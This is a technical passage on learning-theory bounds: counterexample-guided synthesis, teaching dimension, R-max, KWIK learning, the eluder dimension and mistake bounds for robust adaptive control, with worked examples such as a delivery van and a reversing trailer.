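If the sketch allows infinitely many programs, the loop may never end. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), Jha and Seshia asked whether better counterexamples would let the loop succeed on more classes of programs. Their 2015 paper repeats the analysis for learners with and without a limit on memory.

In this analysis, a program is a set of whole numbers, each standing for one possible behaviour. The learner sees a stream of correct behaviours in which every behaviour of the target eventually appears. It also gets a counterexample whenever its proposal contains a behaviour that the target lacks, but not when its proposal merely omits one that the target has. The learner succeeds if all its proposals are correct from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

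An *arbitrary* counterexample can be any wrong behaviour in the proposal, and a *minimal* one is the smallest. A *history-bounded* counterexample has to be smaller than some correct behaviour that the learner has already seen. Engineers get this kind if they never run a simulation for longer than the longest run known to be good. A learner with bounded memory keeps only its current proposal and a fixed amount of other information. Jha and Seshia reached these conclusions:

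| Comparison | Unbounded memory | Bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and arbitrary | equal power | equal power |
| History-bounded and arbitrary | history-bounded is weaker | neither covers the other |

Because minimal and arbitrary counterexamples have equal power, history-bounded ones compare with both in the same way.

A learner can work out minimal counterexamples from arbitrary ones. In an example from the 2014 paper, the target accepts the whole-number points in the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the size of a point is its distance from the centre. If the first proposal accepts every point, the minimal counterexamples can be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which locate the four sides. An arbitrary verifier might return (500, 900) instead. The learner can propose single points in order of distance from the centre. The first nine are in the square and the next four are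 the minimal counterexamples, so the learner finds them all with 13 extra queries. This works for any class if the learner can ask the verifier to check single behaviours.

The two may differ in speed despite having equal power, and the 2014 paper leaves that question open. On the brake problem, minimal counterexamples can be worse. If inputs are ordered by the sum of the two readings, the minimal counterexamples to "return x" and "return y" are (0, 1) and (1, 0). They leave four programs, two of them wrong, whereas (3, 7) and (7, 3) leave only correct ones.

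Jha and Seshia argue that history-bounded counterexamples can be too weak, using sets that contain every number up to some limit, such as the distances a tyre can last. The tyre fails only at distances longer than any it has lasted, so a history-bounded verifier never finds a counterexample. The example doesn't quite prove their point, because a learner can succeed without counterexamples by always proposing the longest distance seen so far as the limit.

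If the candidates include a tyre for every lap limit and one that never wears out, a learner can always find the right one with an arbitrary verifier but not with a history-bounded one. With an arbitrary verifier, the learner proposes the everlasting tyre first and, if that is wrong, switches to the longest distance seen so far. With a history-bounded verifier, the learner sees only successes. If these stop at ten laps, the learner must eventually settle on ten, in case that is the limit. If they later resume and stop at 20, it must settle on 20. If the tyre is everlasting, this can continue indefinitely, and the learner never stops changing its proposal.

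With unbounded memory, a learner can get history-bounded counterexamples from an arbitrary verifier. It looks up its largest recorded success, removes every larger behaviour from its proposal, and asks the verifier to check the rest. With bounded memory, the learner may no longer have that success stored, but it can use a history-bounded verifier to recover the size. The learner proposes a behaviour already known to be wrong, which the verifier rejects only if an earlier success was larger. By proposing larger and larger wrong behaviours until the verifier stops rejecting them, the learner finds out how large its largest success was. It can then check all the smaller behaviours one at a time.

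Jha and Seshia use this idea for a family that mixes infinite sets, which the learner can recognise by their smallest member, with finite sets, which it must list in full. Their proof that arbitrary counterexamples fail on this family has a gap, because it assumes that the learner can propose an infinite set when the target is finite and get no counterexample. An infinite set always contains something outside a finite one. The bottom right entry in the table is therefore less certain than the others.

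### Teaching dimension

The *teaching dimension* of a finite class is the smallest number of examples, given with their correct outputs, that is always enough for a helpful teacher to single out the target, whichever member of the class it is. The teacher chooses the examples knowing the target.

A grid that runs from −10 to 10 in both directions has 53,361 rectangles with at least one point. To teach the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the teacher shows two opposite corners as inside, because any rectangle that contains both contains the whole square. With only one inside point, a smaller rectangle would also fit. The teacher also shows one point just outside each side, because if any of these four were missing, a rectangle one row or column larger would fit. The square therefore needs six examples. No rectangle on the grid needs more, so the teaching dimension is 6.

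Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesis loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension to identify every target. Any fewer would form a shorter teaching set, which is impossible by definition. The proof assumes that the examples alone identify the target. A verifier that can confirm a correct proposal may end the loop sooner, as when four minimal counterexamples were enough to find the square.

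The bound still holds for an ordinary solver in the worst case, where the solver proposes a wrong program whenever one fits the examples. The loop then can't end until the examples have ruled out every wrong program, which makes them a teaching set. Even the most helpful verifier therefore needs at least as many examples as the smallest teaching set contains.

The teaching dimension is at most N − 1 for a class of N candidates, and some classes reach this limit. If at most one of 1,000 mountain roads is open, there are 1,001 candidates, and a teacher must show that all 1,000 roads are closed to prove that none is open. If exactly one road is open, a single example is enough, although an unhelpful verifier can still force 999 counterexamples. Finding the smallest set of examples is NP-hard. Each input rules out some of the wrong programs, and choosing the fewest inputs that rule out all of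 them is the minimum set cover problem.

### Rounds in practice

In practice, synthesis loops often end long before the worst case. An early sketch of the AES encryption cipher left more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each for the solver to fill in, which it did after about 600 candidates. There are 2^32,768 ways to fill 1,024 such holes, so the guarantee that each counterexample rules out at least one program is useless here. Even the halving bound is 32,768 counterexamples. Much of the difference is probably because AES produces 128 bits of output at a time, and a wrong constant is unlikely to give the right 128 bits by chance.

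Many recent systems use a language model as the solver. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) reports 15 runs in which a model wrote safety-critical Java programs and revised them using a verifier's feedback. Every run passed all the checks in two or three iterations (median two), so the first draft needed only one or two repairs. The largest case study, with 81 requirements, took no more iterations than the smallest, with 23. But there were only three case studies, and each repair could use the results of many checks at once, which give more information than a single counterexample.

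Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, found that the loop often fails on harder problems. The models had to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. On the hardest group of simple patterns, GPT-oss-120B, which they used for the main tests, succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random examples and 38.1% with counterexamples and extra steps for reflection and repair. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7% with the same method. Finite-state machines with at most nine states can recognise all these patterns, so L* would need at most eight counterexamples for each, although it would also test strings of its own choosing.

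Liu and colleagues also noticed that a language model may propose a pattern that contradicts examples it has already seen. The model can therefore repeat an old mistake, so the argument that the loop must end fails even for a finite list. To address this, they check each proposal against all earlier counterexamples and, if it fails, ask the model to try again, up to a fixed number of times. Using counterexamples that each stood for a whole group of similar strings raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7% for patterns with two levels of nested repetition.

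Without a guarantee that the loop will end, engineers have to decide when to stop it. *ConVer* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes *contracts*, statements of what each function in a program requires and guarantees. If a function violates its contract, the model relaxes the contract. If the contracts are too weak to prove the whole program correct, the model strengthens them. The tool allows five rounds of these repairs, then up to five more with a second method that takes all the earlier counterexamples into account. If the proof still fails, the tool reports the result as inconclusive, because the model may have missed contracts that would work.

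## Planning in an unknown decision process

A synthesis tool can check a program before anyone relies on it, but a planner that searches a learned model often has no verifier, so the first real test of its plan is the drive. This problem is usually studied as a *decision process*. At each step a vehicle is in one of S states, and the planner chooses one of A actions, which leads to a next state and earns a reward. The engineers can always see the current state, unlike the state of the anti-theft lock, but they have to learn where the actions lead and what rewards they earn.

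### One entry for each failure

Suppose a delivery van works in a town with 100 junctions, and at each junction it can take one of four streets. The model is a table with 400 entries, one for each street at each junction, and each entry gives the next junction and the driving time. For now, the outcome of taking a given street from a given junction never changes.

A plan fails when the van ends up somewhere unexpected or takes longer than predicted. At the first step where the real outcome differed from the table, the van was still at the junction the model had predicted, so the planner used the entry for the correct junction, and that entry is wrong. The engineers replace it with the observed outcome, which stays correct because outcomes never change. Each failed plan removes at least one wrong entry, so there can be at most 400 failed plans across all destinations, or 30 if only 30 entries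 are wrong at the start.

The proof requires the engineers to see where the van first departed from the prediction, not just that it arrived late.

In some towns, the number of failures comes close to the limit. Suppose the table initially shows every street leading straight to the customer, but the customer is actually at the last of 100 junctions in a row. At each earlier junction, three streets lead back to the depot and one leads to the next junction. If the planner always happens to try the useful street last, it fails four times at each of the first 98 junctions and three times at the 99th, for a total of 395 failures.

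Counting the possible tables gives a weaker bound. The junction in each entry could be any of 100, so even without the driving times there are 100⁴⁰⁰ possible tables, and the halving bound is 2,657 mistakes. The bound of 400 is lower because each correction reveals a whole entry. No learner can guarantee fewer than 400 mistakes in Littlestone's game, since an adversary can ask about every entry once and contradict each prediction.

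This class does not generalise, because any table could be the true one. Correcting one entry leaves the other 399 as uncertain as before. If the van is slow on one cobbled street, the entries for the other cobbled streets stay the same. The bound therefore grows with the number of entries in the table. With ten levels of load and ten of tyre temperature, there are 10,000 states and up to 40,000 exploits. If position and speed are continuous, the table has infinitely many entries and there is no bound. The van almost never returns to the same state, so old corrections rarely help. Rounding the states into cells makes the table finite again, but states in the same cell may have different outcomes, so an entry may have no single correct value.

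### Random outcomes

In a real town, the same street may be clear one day and blocked the next. Each entry then needs a probability for every possible next state, which makes the model a *Markov decision process*, and a single failure no longer proves that an entry is wrong.

A short record can lead to exploits. Suppose 20 streets are each clear nine days out of ten, and the van has tried each of them ten times. The chance that a given street was clear every time is 35%, so about seven streets will have a perfect record. The planner predicts that these streets are never blocked and therefore prefers them, but each is blocked one day in ten.

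*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) deals with this by separating known entries from unknown ones. The algorithm requires R_max, the largest possible reward for a single step, as an input.

1. At the start every entry is unknown. In the model, an unknown entry earns R_max and leads to an imaginary state in which every action earns R_max for ever.
2. The planner finds the plan with the highest expected reward over the next T steps and follows it for T steps, or until another entry becomes known.
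3. The algorithm records every outcome. When an entry has m recorded outcomes, the algorithm marks it as known and replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies.

The guarantee comes from a lemma that any plan either earns nearly as much as the best possible plan or has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown entry. To prove it, assume that the known entries are exactly right, and let p be the probability that the plan reaches an unknown entry within T steps.

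- The plan's average reward in the model is at least that of the best plan in the real world. Rewards in the model are never lower than the real ones, and the planner chose the plan that does best in the model.
- The model and the real world differ only on paths that reach an unknown entry. The average reward on any path lies between 0 and R_max, so the plan earns at most p·R_max less in the real world than in the model.
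- The plan therefore falls short of the best real plan by at most p·R_max.

If a plan falls short by more than a tenth of R_max, it must have had more than a one in ten chance of reaching an unknown entry. Neither the planner nor the engineers need to know in advance whether a particular plan will collect a high reward or reveal an unknown entry.

The van can visit unknown entries at most 400m times before all of them are known, so the expected number of plans that fall short by more than a tenth of R_max is at most 4,000m. The estimates for known entries are not exact, but Brafman and Tennenholtz show that small errors in the probabilities change a plan's value only slightly. To keep the errors small enough, their proof sets m to at least (4·S·T·R_max/ε)³, where ε is the permitted shortfall. With 100 states, ten steps and ε at a tenth of R_max, that is 64 trillion visits to each entry, far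 more than a van could make.

The lemma also holds when an opponent influences where the van goes, which is why Brafman and Tennenholtz stated it for games. If the opponent keeps the van among known entries, the model's predictions are right and the van earns what the planner expected.

### Counting suboptimal steps

When outcomes are random, a good plan can fail through bad luck, so counting failed plans no longer measures the model's errors. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, counted suboptimal steps instead. A step is suboptimal if, from the current state, the learner's expected discounted reward is more than ε below the best possible. With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as one now.

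Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gave bounds on this count that hold with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, R-max takes at most

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

suboptimal steps if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the town with 100 junctions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 40 trillion.

Their proof follows the same pattern as the lemma. With these values, it covers the learner's next 46 steps. If the chance of meeting an unknown entry in those steps is below one in 200, the learner's behaviour is already close to optimal. Otherwise, the stretch has at least a one in 200 chance of adding a visit to an unknown entry. There can be at most 400m such visits, so the number of these stretches is also limited.

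R-max has to estimate a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, which explains the factor S²A in its bound. *Delayed Q-learning*, another algorithm that Strehl and colleagues analysed, estimates only one value for each state and action. Its bound is SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), so doubling the number of junctions doubles this bound but quadruples the one for R-max. For the town with 100 junctions, however, the bound for Delayed Q-learning is ten times as large. Strehl and colleagues also proved that on some decision processes every algorithm needs at least on the order of SA/ε² suboptimal steps, which is 40,000 for this town. The upper bound for R-max is a billion times larger than this lower bound, so neither is much help in predicting how many bad steps a real van will take.

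Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant called V-MAX, observed that R-max does poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random. All untried actions have the same imaginary value, so the planner cannot rank them.

Strehl and colleagues compare their count of suboptimal steps with Littlestone's mistake bound. Both limit the total number of errors but not when they happen. However, a suboptimal step is a poor choice of action, while a mistake in Littlestone's sense is a wrong prediction. A model may make many wrong predictions about streets that no good plan uses, and these cause no suboptimal steps.

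The definition can also hide the worst failures, because it compares the learner with the best that anyone could do from the current state. If the van drives into a river, the best possible reward from the riverbed is zero, so every later step is optimal and only the suboptimal steps that led there count as mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that their results are mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other, so the guarantees suit a van that can always return to the depot.

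### Optimism and pessimism

R-max is *optimistic*, since it treats an unknown entry as the best thing that could happen. A *pessimistic* planner treats it as the worst.

Suppose that outcomes are fixed again and that the van has a tested route to a customer that takes 60 minutes. The best route takes 40 minutes but uses streets that nobody has tried. A pessimistic planner assumes that every untried street is a dead end, so it uses only tested streets. None of its plans fails, but the van takes 60 minutes on every delivery, which wastes 200,000 minutes over 10,000 deliveries. Without any tested route, the planner would not send the van out at all.

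An optimistic planner assumes that every untried street leads straight to the customer. Its plans can fail at most 400 times, because each failure reveals a new entry. Once it chooses a route made only of tested streets, that route must be the best, because the model never underestimates the alternatives. If a failed plan wastes an hour on average, 400 failures waste 24,000 minutes, which the van recovers in 1,200 deliveries.

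The comparison changes if failures are expensive. Suppose each failure wrecks a van worth 50,000 euros and an hour of driving costs 30 euros. The 200,000 minutes then cost about 100,000 euros, the price of two wrecks, so the engineers should accept the slower route unless they expect to find the faster one within two failures. They can also treat some unknowns optimistically and others pessimistically, for example by assuming that an untried street is fast but that an untried speed is unsafe. The planner can then miss the best plan only if that plan needs a speed that nobody has tested.

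Prior knowledge can lower the mistake bound for R-max. No route to the customer can be faster than a straight line at the speed limit, so the engineers can use that travel time as the optimistic estimate for an untried street. Strehl and colleagues call an estimate that is never too pessimistic an *admissible heuristic*. Their bound for R-max counts only entries whose optimistic value is no more than ε below the best value available from that state. If the straight-line estimate rules out three of the four streets at every junction, the bound counts 100 entries instead of 400.

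Planners that explore only by occasional random choices can take far longer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example with a chain of N states, where one action moves forward and the other moves back. Only the last state gives a reward, and each attempt has just enough steps to reach it. If the learner's initial estimates are all 0, it finds the reward only by chance, which takes 2^(N−1) attempts on average, or 524,288 for 20 states. If the initial estimates are all 1, they lead the learner to try each untested action, and at most 40 attempts are suboptimal for 20 states, one for each pair of state and action.

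They also point out that when a model generalises, correcting one entry changes the estimates for others, and may lower the value of an untried action below its true value. The planner then avoids that action and never discovers the error. Their algorithm, *optimistic constraint propagation*, prevents this by using each observation to rule out value functions and assigning each action the highest value that any remaining function allows. In their experiments on a chain and on balancing an inverted pendulum, it did orders of magnitude better than least-squares value iteration, a standard method.

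### "Knows what it knows" learning

An optimistic planner has to distinguish the predictions its data support from those they don't. This is easy with a table, but a fitted formula gives a number for every input, including inputs unlike any in its data. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a type of learner, called KWIK, that makes this distinction explicit.

An adversary chooses the inputs, as in Littlestone's game. For each input, the learner either gives an output or answers "I don't know". Every output it gives must be accurate to within ε, and the run fails if any of them is not. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. If the learner answers "I don't know", it sees the true output, possibly with noise. The bound limits how often it may give this answer.

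Li, Littman and Walsh use a small road network to show why a planner needs such a learner. The cost of driving each road is a weighted sum of its three features. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but they are unknown to the planner. On the first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit all the costs observed so far, and they predict a cost of 14 for the top route. A planner that uses these fitted weights will keep taking the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12.

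A KWIK learner checks whether the data determine the cost of each road. If a road's features are a weighted sum of the features of roads already seen, its cost is the same weighted sum of their costs. Otherwise, the learner outputs "I don't know", and the planner can assume that the cost is zero. In the example, the planner tries the top route next and finds that it has the lowest cost. Every "I don't know" adds a road whose features are linearly independent of the earlier ones. With d features there can be only d such roads, so the planner takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

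The same learner also works in Littlestone's game. It can guess whenever it would answer "I don't know", so its bound on those answers becomes a mistake bound. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can lead to far more "I don't know" answers than the original learner made mistakes. Suppose a rule outputs 1 only when every condition on an unknown list holds, and there are 40 conditions to choose from. A learner that predicts 0 whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million, because it can't guess even when a guess would usually be harmless.

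The singleton class gives an even larger gap. If at most one of 1,000 mountain roads is open, the Littlestone dimension is 1, but a KWIK learner can't be sure that an untested road is closed. If the adversary asks about the roads one at a time and all of them are closed, the learner answers "I don't know" 1,000 times.

The larger number is the relevant one for a planner, because a model that marks every road as closed causes no exploits but never leads the planner to the open road.

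Structure in the class can reduce the number of "I don't know" answers. In another example by Li, Littman and Walsh, a bar has a group of regulars, one of whom starts fights unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, a table of all possible groups has 1,048,576 entries, but there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Each time the learner answers "I don't know", the observed outcome rules out at least one pair, so it gives at most 379 such answers. The halving algorithm would make at most eight mistakes.

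KWIK learners can also be combined. Suppose the van's state has ten components with ten possible values each, such as load, fuel and tyre temperature. With four actions, the full table has 40 billion entries. If the next value of each component depends only on its own current value, one other component and the action, ten tables of 400 entries are enough. The combined learner outputs "I don't know" whenever any of the ten component learners does, so the bound is 4,000. The engineers have to know which components depend on which, or learn that too, which raises the bound.

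Li, Littman and Walsh left open whether some dimension of the class determines the number of "I don't know" answers, as the Littlestone dimension determines the number of mistakes.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced a related measure in 2013, the *eluder dimension*. It is roughly how many times in a row candidates that fit all the past data can be wrong about the next input. For functions with outputs 0 and 1, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … for which there are a true function f* and candidates f₁, f₂, … such that each fᵢ agrees with f* on all the inputs before xᵢ but disagrees with it on xᵢ.

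When rewards have no noise, the eluder dimension limits how many suboptimal plans an optimistic planner tries. Suppose that each candidate assigns a reward to every plan. The planner keeps the candidates that fit the rewards seen so far and chooses the plan with the highest reward under any of them. Call the plan x and the candidate f. The true function is still among the candidates, so f(x) is at least as high as the best true reward. If x earns less than that, f is wrong about x, although it was right about every earlier plan. The suboptimal plans therefore form a sequence of the kind in the definition, which can't be longer than the eluder dimension.

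Wen and Van Roy extended this to plans with many steps. If the system is deterministic and the true value function is in the hypothesis class, the number of attempts in which their algorithm acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension of that class.

In the mountain road example, suppose every road is actually closed and candidate i has only road i open. Candidate i is right about all the earlier roads and wrong about road i, so the eluder dimension is 1,000, while the Littlestone dimension is 1. The table compares four classes.

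| Class | Littlestone dimension | Most "I don't know" answers | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 roads, at most one open | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safe limit on a scale of 127 speeds | 7 | 127 | 127 |
| Whether an odd number of switches is on, in an unknown subset of 20 switches | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Table with 400 free entries | 400 | 400 | 400 |

In the safe-limit example, the large numbers come partly from optimism. An optimistic planner works down from 127 km/h and may slide every time, whereas with bisection the car slides at most seven times. In the mountain-road example, no change of method helps much, because the van has to drive the roads to find the open one.

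*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) explains what makes the eluder dimension large for functions with two outputs, using two other measures of a class. The *star number* is the largest number of functions in the class that each differ from some base function on exactly one of a set of inputs, with a different input for each function. The *threshold dimension* is defined similarly for threshold functions, which change output at a single cutoff along an ordered set of inputs. It is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The eluder dimension is at least as large as each of these two measures, and at most 4 to the power of the larger one.

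The proof of the upper bound uses Ramsey theory. Take a long sequence of inputs and candidates as in the definition of the eluder dimension. Each candidate is wrong on its own input and right on all earlier ones, but may be right or wrong on later ones. Connect every two positions in the sequence with a line, red if the earlier candidate is right on the later input and blue if it is wrong. If the sequence is long enough, some large group of positions has lines of only one colour. If the lines are red, each candidate in the group is wrong only on its own input, which gives a singleton class. If they are blue, each candidate is wrong from its own input onwards, which gives a threshold class.

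A finite mistake bound is not enough to limit how many plans do worse than predicted. The eluder dimension gives a limit only if the class also has no arbitrarily large star sets. In a star set, for each input, some model in the class disagrees with a reference model on that input and agrees with it on all the others.

### Linear functions and a single neuron

For functions with real-valued outputs, a candidate counts as wrong if its error on the next input exceeds ε, and as fitting the past if its squared errors on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε². Li, Foster and colleagues use a definition that compares each candidate with one fixed true function. Russo and Van Roy's original definition compares pairs of candidates, and the value it gives is never smaller.

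For linear functions of d features whose coefficient vector has length at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(R/ε), and Li, Foster and colleagues show that this is tight up to a constant. If the data were exact and candidates had to fit it exactly, there would be at most d disappointments, as in the road network. The logarithm comes from allowing small errors on the past inputs. For ten features and an R a thousand times as large as ε, d·ln(R/ε) is about 69 regardless of the number of states, whereas a table would need an entry for each state.

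Many models pass a linear score through a curve, such as one that turns it into a probability. If the curve's slope always lies between μ and L, the upper bound grows by a factor of about (L/μ)², so it is very large when the curve is nearly flat in places. Li, Foster and colleagues did not know whether this factor was necessary. *Eluder dimension* (2026) gives a lower bound for such models that involves the ratio between the curve's slope at zero and its slope further out.

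If the curve is flat in places, the eluder dimension can be enormous. The standard example is the *ReLU*, a common unit in neural networks, which outputs its linear score if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU with d inputs is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). With 20 inputs and an ε of R/40, this lower bound is ten billion.

The proof uses many directions that are all sufficiently far apart. For each direction, some setting of the neuron gives a positive output near that direction and 0 near all the others. If the correct output is 0 everywhere, each of these settings fits the inputs for all earlier directions but is wrong on the input for its own direction. In 20 dimensions, there can be billions of such directions.

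Generalising across inputs doesn't require a linear model. For the 20 switches in the table, the eluder dimension is at most 20, but any model that reproduces these functions by passing a linear score through an increasing curve needs at least 1,023 features. Li, Foster and colleagues used this class to show that the eluder dimension can be exponentially smaller than the number of features such a model needs.

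The large value for a ReLU limits what can be proved about the optimistic planner, but it doesn't show that every planner must fail that often. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that a different algorithm does better on the same class.

### Learned world models

Planners now search neural world models that contain far more than one neuron. A network that can reproduce every single ReLU has an eluder dimension at least as large as that of a single ReLU, so the argument for optimistic planners gives no useful limit on the number of exploits. Sommer and Schilling's experiment stopped after two rounds of retraining. It shows that retraining can help, but not how many rounds it would take before a planner found no more exploits.

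A network with ten million weights of 16 bits each can compute at most 2^160,000,000 different functions. If the robot's true behaviour were one of them, the halving algorithm would make at most 160 million mistakes, but no computer could take a majority vote over that many functions. An optimistic planner may rule out only one candidate with each failure, so the only comparable bound for it is 2^160,000,000 − 1 failures. Ordinary retraining may undo old corrections, so it doesn't have even this guarantee.

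Engineers can get a usable count by applying the theory to a smaller part of the system. Suppose they keep the physics of the robot arm fixed and learn only ten coefficients, such as masses and friction values, that enter the predictions linearly. If the equations are right and the measurements exact, the learner answers "I don't know" at most ten times for each predicted quantity. Relying on the equations is a stronger assumption than a neural network needs.

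## Controlling a physical system with unknown parameters

The limit of ten "I don't know" answers for the robot arm assumed exact measurements. Gusts, bumps and sensor noise also affect real measurements, so a learner may never determine a coefficient exactly, however many measurements it takes. A controller also has to act while it learns, and a bad action leaves the system in a worse position for the next step. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) proved a bound on the total number of mistakes in this situation.

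Suppose a car reverses a trailer along a straight line. The trailer's sideways offset from the line is x decimetres, and in each time step it changes to

a·x + u + w,

where u is the steering correction and w is a push of at most 1 dm to either side from bumps in the road. Without steering, the offset multiplies by a in every step. The value of a depends on the trailer's length and load. It never changes, but the engineers know only that it lies between 0 and 10.

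In the general problem, the next state is an unknown function of the time, the current state and the input. The engineers know a family of functions that contains it, with parameters in a bounded set. A specification lists the acceptable states and inputs for each step, and a *mistake* is any step that violates it. For the trailer, a mistake is an offset of more than 2 dm, so a wrong prediction that leaves the trailer within 2 dm doesn't count.

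### The algorithm

At every step, the algorithm does three things.

1. It adds the latest state and input to the record.
2. It works out which parameters are *consistent* with the record, meaning that some disturbances within the limit would explain everything observed. It chooses one of these, and changes its choice as little as it can over time.
3. It applies the controller that the engineers designed for the chosen parameter.

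For the trailer, the controller for a value θ steers by −θx, which cancels the offset exactly if θ is right and there is no bump. It also works when θ is slightly off. If θ is within 1/3 of the true a, the next offset is at most a third of the current one plus 1 dm, so an offset of 6 dm falls to at most 3 dm and then to at most 2 dm.

A short calculation shows why the choice should move little. Suppose the algorithm chose θ at one step and θ′ at the next. Since θ′ is consistent with the record, some push w′ of at most 1 dm explains the new offset as θ′x − θx + w′. The new offset is therefore at most

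|θ′ − θ|·|x| + 1.

This formula does not contain the true a. However wrong the chosen value is, the offset can grow larger than a single bump could make it only if the data force that value to change.

### Nested convex body chasing

Finding a rule that moves little is a known problem in online algorithms called *nested convex body chasing*. An adversary reveals convex sets one at a time, each inside the one before, and the player must always be at a point in the latest set. The *competitive ratio* compares the player's total movement with that of someone who knew all the sets in advance. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (2026) credits Bubeck and colleagues with a rule whose ratio is of order √(d log(1 + d)) when both start from the same point in d dimensions.

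Ho and colleagues use a more lenient comparison, measuring the player's total movement against the distance an informed player would have to move from the worst starting point. Suppose the range for a shrinks from 0–10 to 5–10 and then to the single value 5. A player who always stands at the midpoint moves from 5 to 7.5 and back, a total distance of 5. An informed player who started at 5 would not move at all, but one who started at 0 or 10 would also have to move 5.

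One rule for n parameters, the *greedy* rule, moves to the nearest consistent point. Another chooses the *Steiner point*, found by taking the consistent set's farthest point in each direction and averaging over all directions. For a range, this is the midpoint. With ten parameters, the greedy rule's proven ratio is about 2.8 million, while the Steiner point moves at most n/2 = 5 times the diameter of the original set.

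Both rules need the set of parameters consistent with the measurements to be convex. It is convex when the parameters enter the equations linearly, because each measurement then restricts them to a strip between two parallel planes. This holds for many robot arms, whose equations of motion are a table of known functions multiplied by a list of unknown constants. Unlike the cuts in the search for a Lyapunov function, these restrictions may remove little or no volume, so the proof is based on how far the chosen parameters move.

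### The bound and its proof

The bound depends on four quantities.

- D is the diameter of the set of possible parameters.
- ρ is the *robustness margin*, the size of parameter error that the controllers tolerate.
- M is the largest number of mistakes the controllers make if every parameter they receive is within ρ of the truth.
- γ is the competitive ratio of the rule that chooses parameters, so that the choice moves at most γD in total.

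The number of mistakes over all time is then at most

M(2γD/ρ + 1).

To prove this, we divide time into stretches. A new stretch starts whenever the chosen parameter is more than ρ/2 away from its value at the start of the current stretch. Each new stretch requires a movement of more than ρ/2, and the total movement is at most γD, so there are at most 2γD/ρ + 1 stretches.

The last parameter chosen in a stretch is within ρ of every other parameter chosen in that stretch, and it is consistent with everything recorded up to then. The events of the stretch could therefore have happened if this parameter had been the true one and the controllers had received slightly wrong values of it. By the definition of M, the stretch contains at most M mistakes. The true parameter may be far away, so the algorithm can stop making mistakes without ever finding it.

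The same argument bounds the number of mistakes in any period in terms of how much the set of parameters consistent with the data shrinks during it. If the set does not shrink, the period contains at most M mistakes.

If the consistent parameters do not form a convex set, Ho and colleagues have a weaker bound. It requires that a controller, once it meets the specification, keeps meeting it as long as the parameter error is at most ρ. The bound replaces 2γD/ρ with the number of parameter points that fit in the set when spaced a certain distance apart. With three parameters and 100 such points along each, this number is a million, and each additional parameter multiplies it by 100.

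### The trailer in numbers

Suppose a is 10 and the midpoint rule starts with θ = 5. A bump pushes the trailer from the line to an offset of 1 dm. This gives no information about a, because a multiplied an offset of 0. The next two bumps push by −1 dm and +1 dm. The table compares the midpoint rule with the greedy rule.

| Step | Range for a | Midpoint: offset, chosen value | Greedy: offset, chosen value |
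|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 1 dm, 5 | 1 dm, 5 |
| 2 | 8 to 10 | 4 dm, 9 | 4 dm, 8 |
| 3 | exactly 10 | 5 dm, 10 | 9 dm, 10 |
| 4 | exactly 10 | at most 1 dm, 10 | at most 1 dm, 10 |

Both rules make two mistakes and move the chosen value by 5 in total, but the greedy rule moves it less at first and lets the trailer swing almost twice as far.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) solves this one-parameter problem exactly. If the range of possible values of a has length D and each bump is at most 1, the midpoint rule never lets the offset exceed 1 + D/2, which is 6 dm here. No controller can guarantee less. After the first bump, the trailer is 1 dm off the line and a may still be anything from 0 to 10. For any steering correction, the results for a = 0 and a = 10 lie 10 dm apart, so one of them is at least 5 dm from the line, and another bump can push the trailer 1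 dm farther, to at least 6 dm.

The upper bound relies on larger offsets giving more information about a. An unexpectedly large offset is possible only if a lies near one end of the range, so it rules out most of the other values. Let L be the length of the range at some step, x the offset one step later, and L′ the length of the range that remains then. Ho proves that L′·|x| is at most L. The midpoint of the remaining range differs from a by at most L′/2, so the following offset is at most L′·|x|/2 + 1, which is at most L/2 + 1.

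The same inequality limits the number of mistakes to three, however wide the range of possible values of a is at the start. When the offset exceeds 2 dm, the next step narrows that range to less than 2/2 = 1, because bumps can blur the result by only 2 dm in total. Two steps after that, the offset is below 1.5 dm and stays there. All three mistakes can happen. For example, if a is 10 and the bumps are 0.6, −0.95, −1 and 1, the offsets are 0.6, 2.05, 2.33 and 2.14 dm, and the last three are mistakes.

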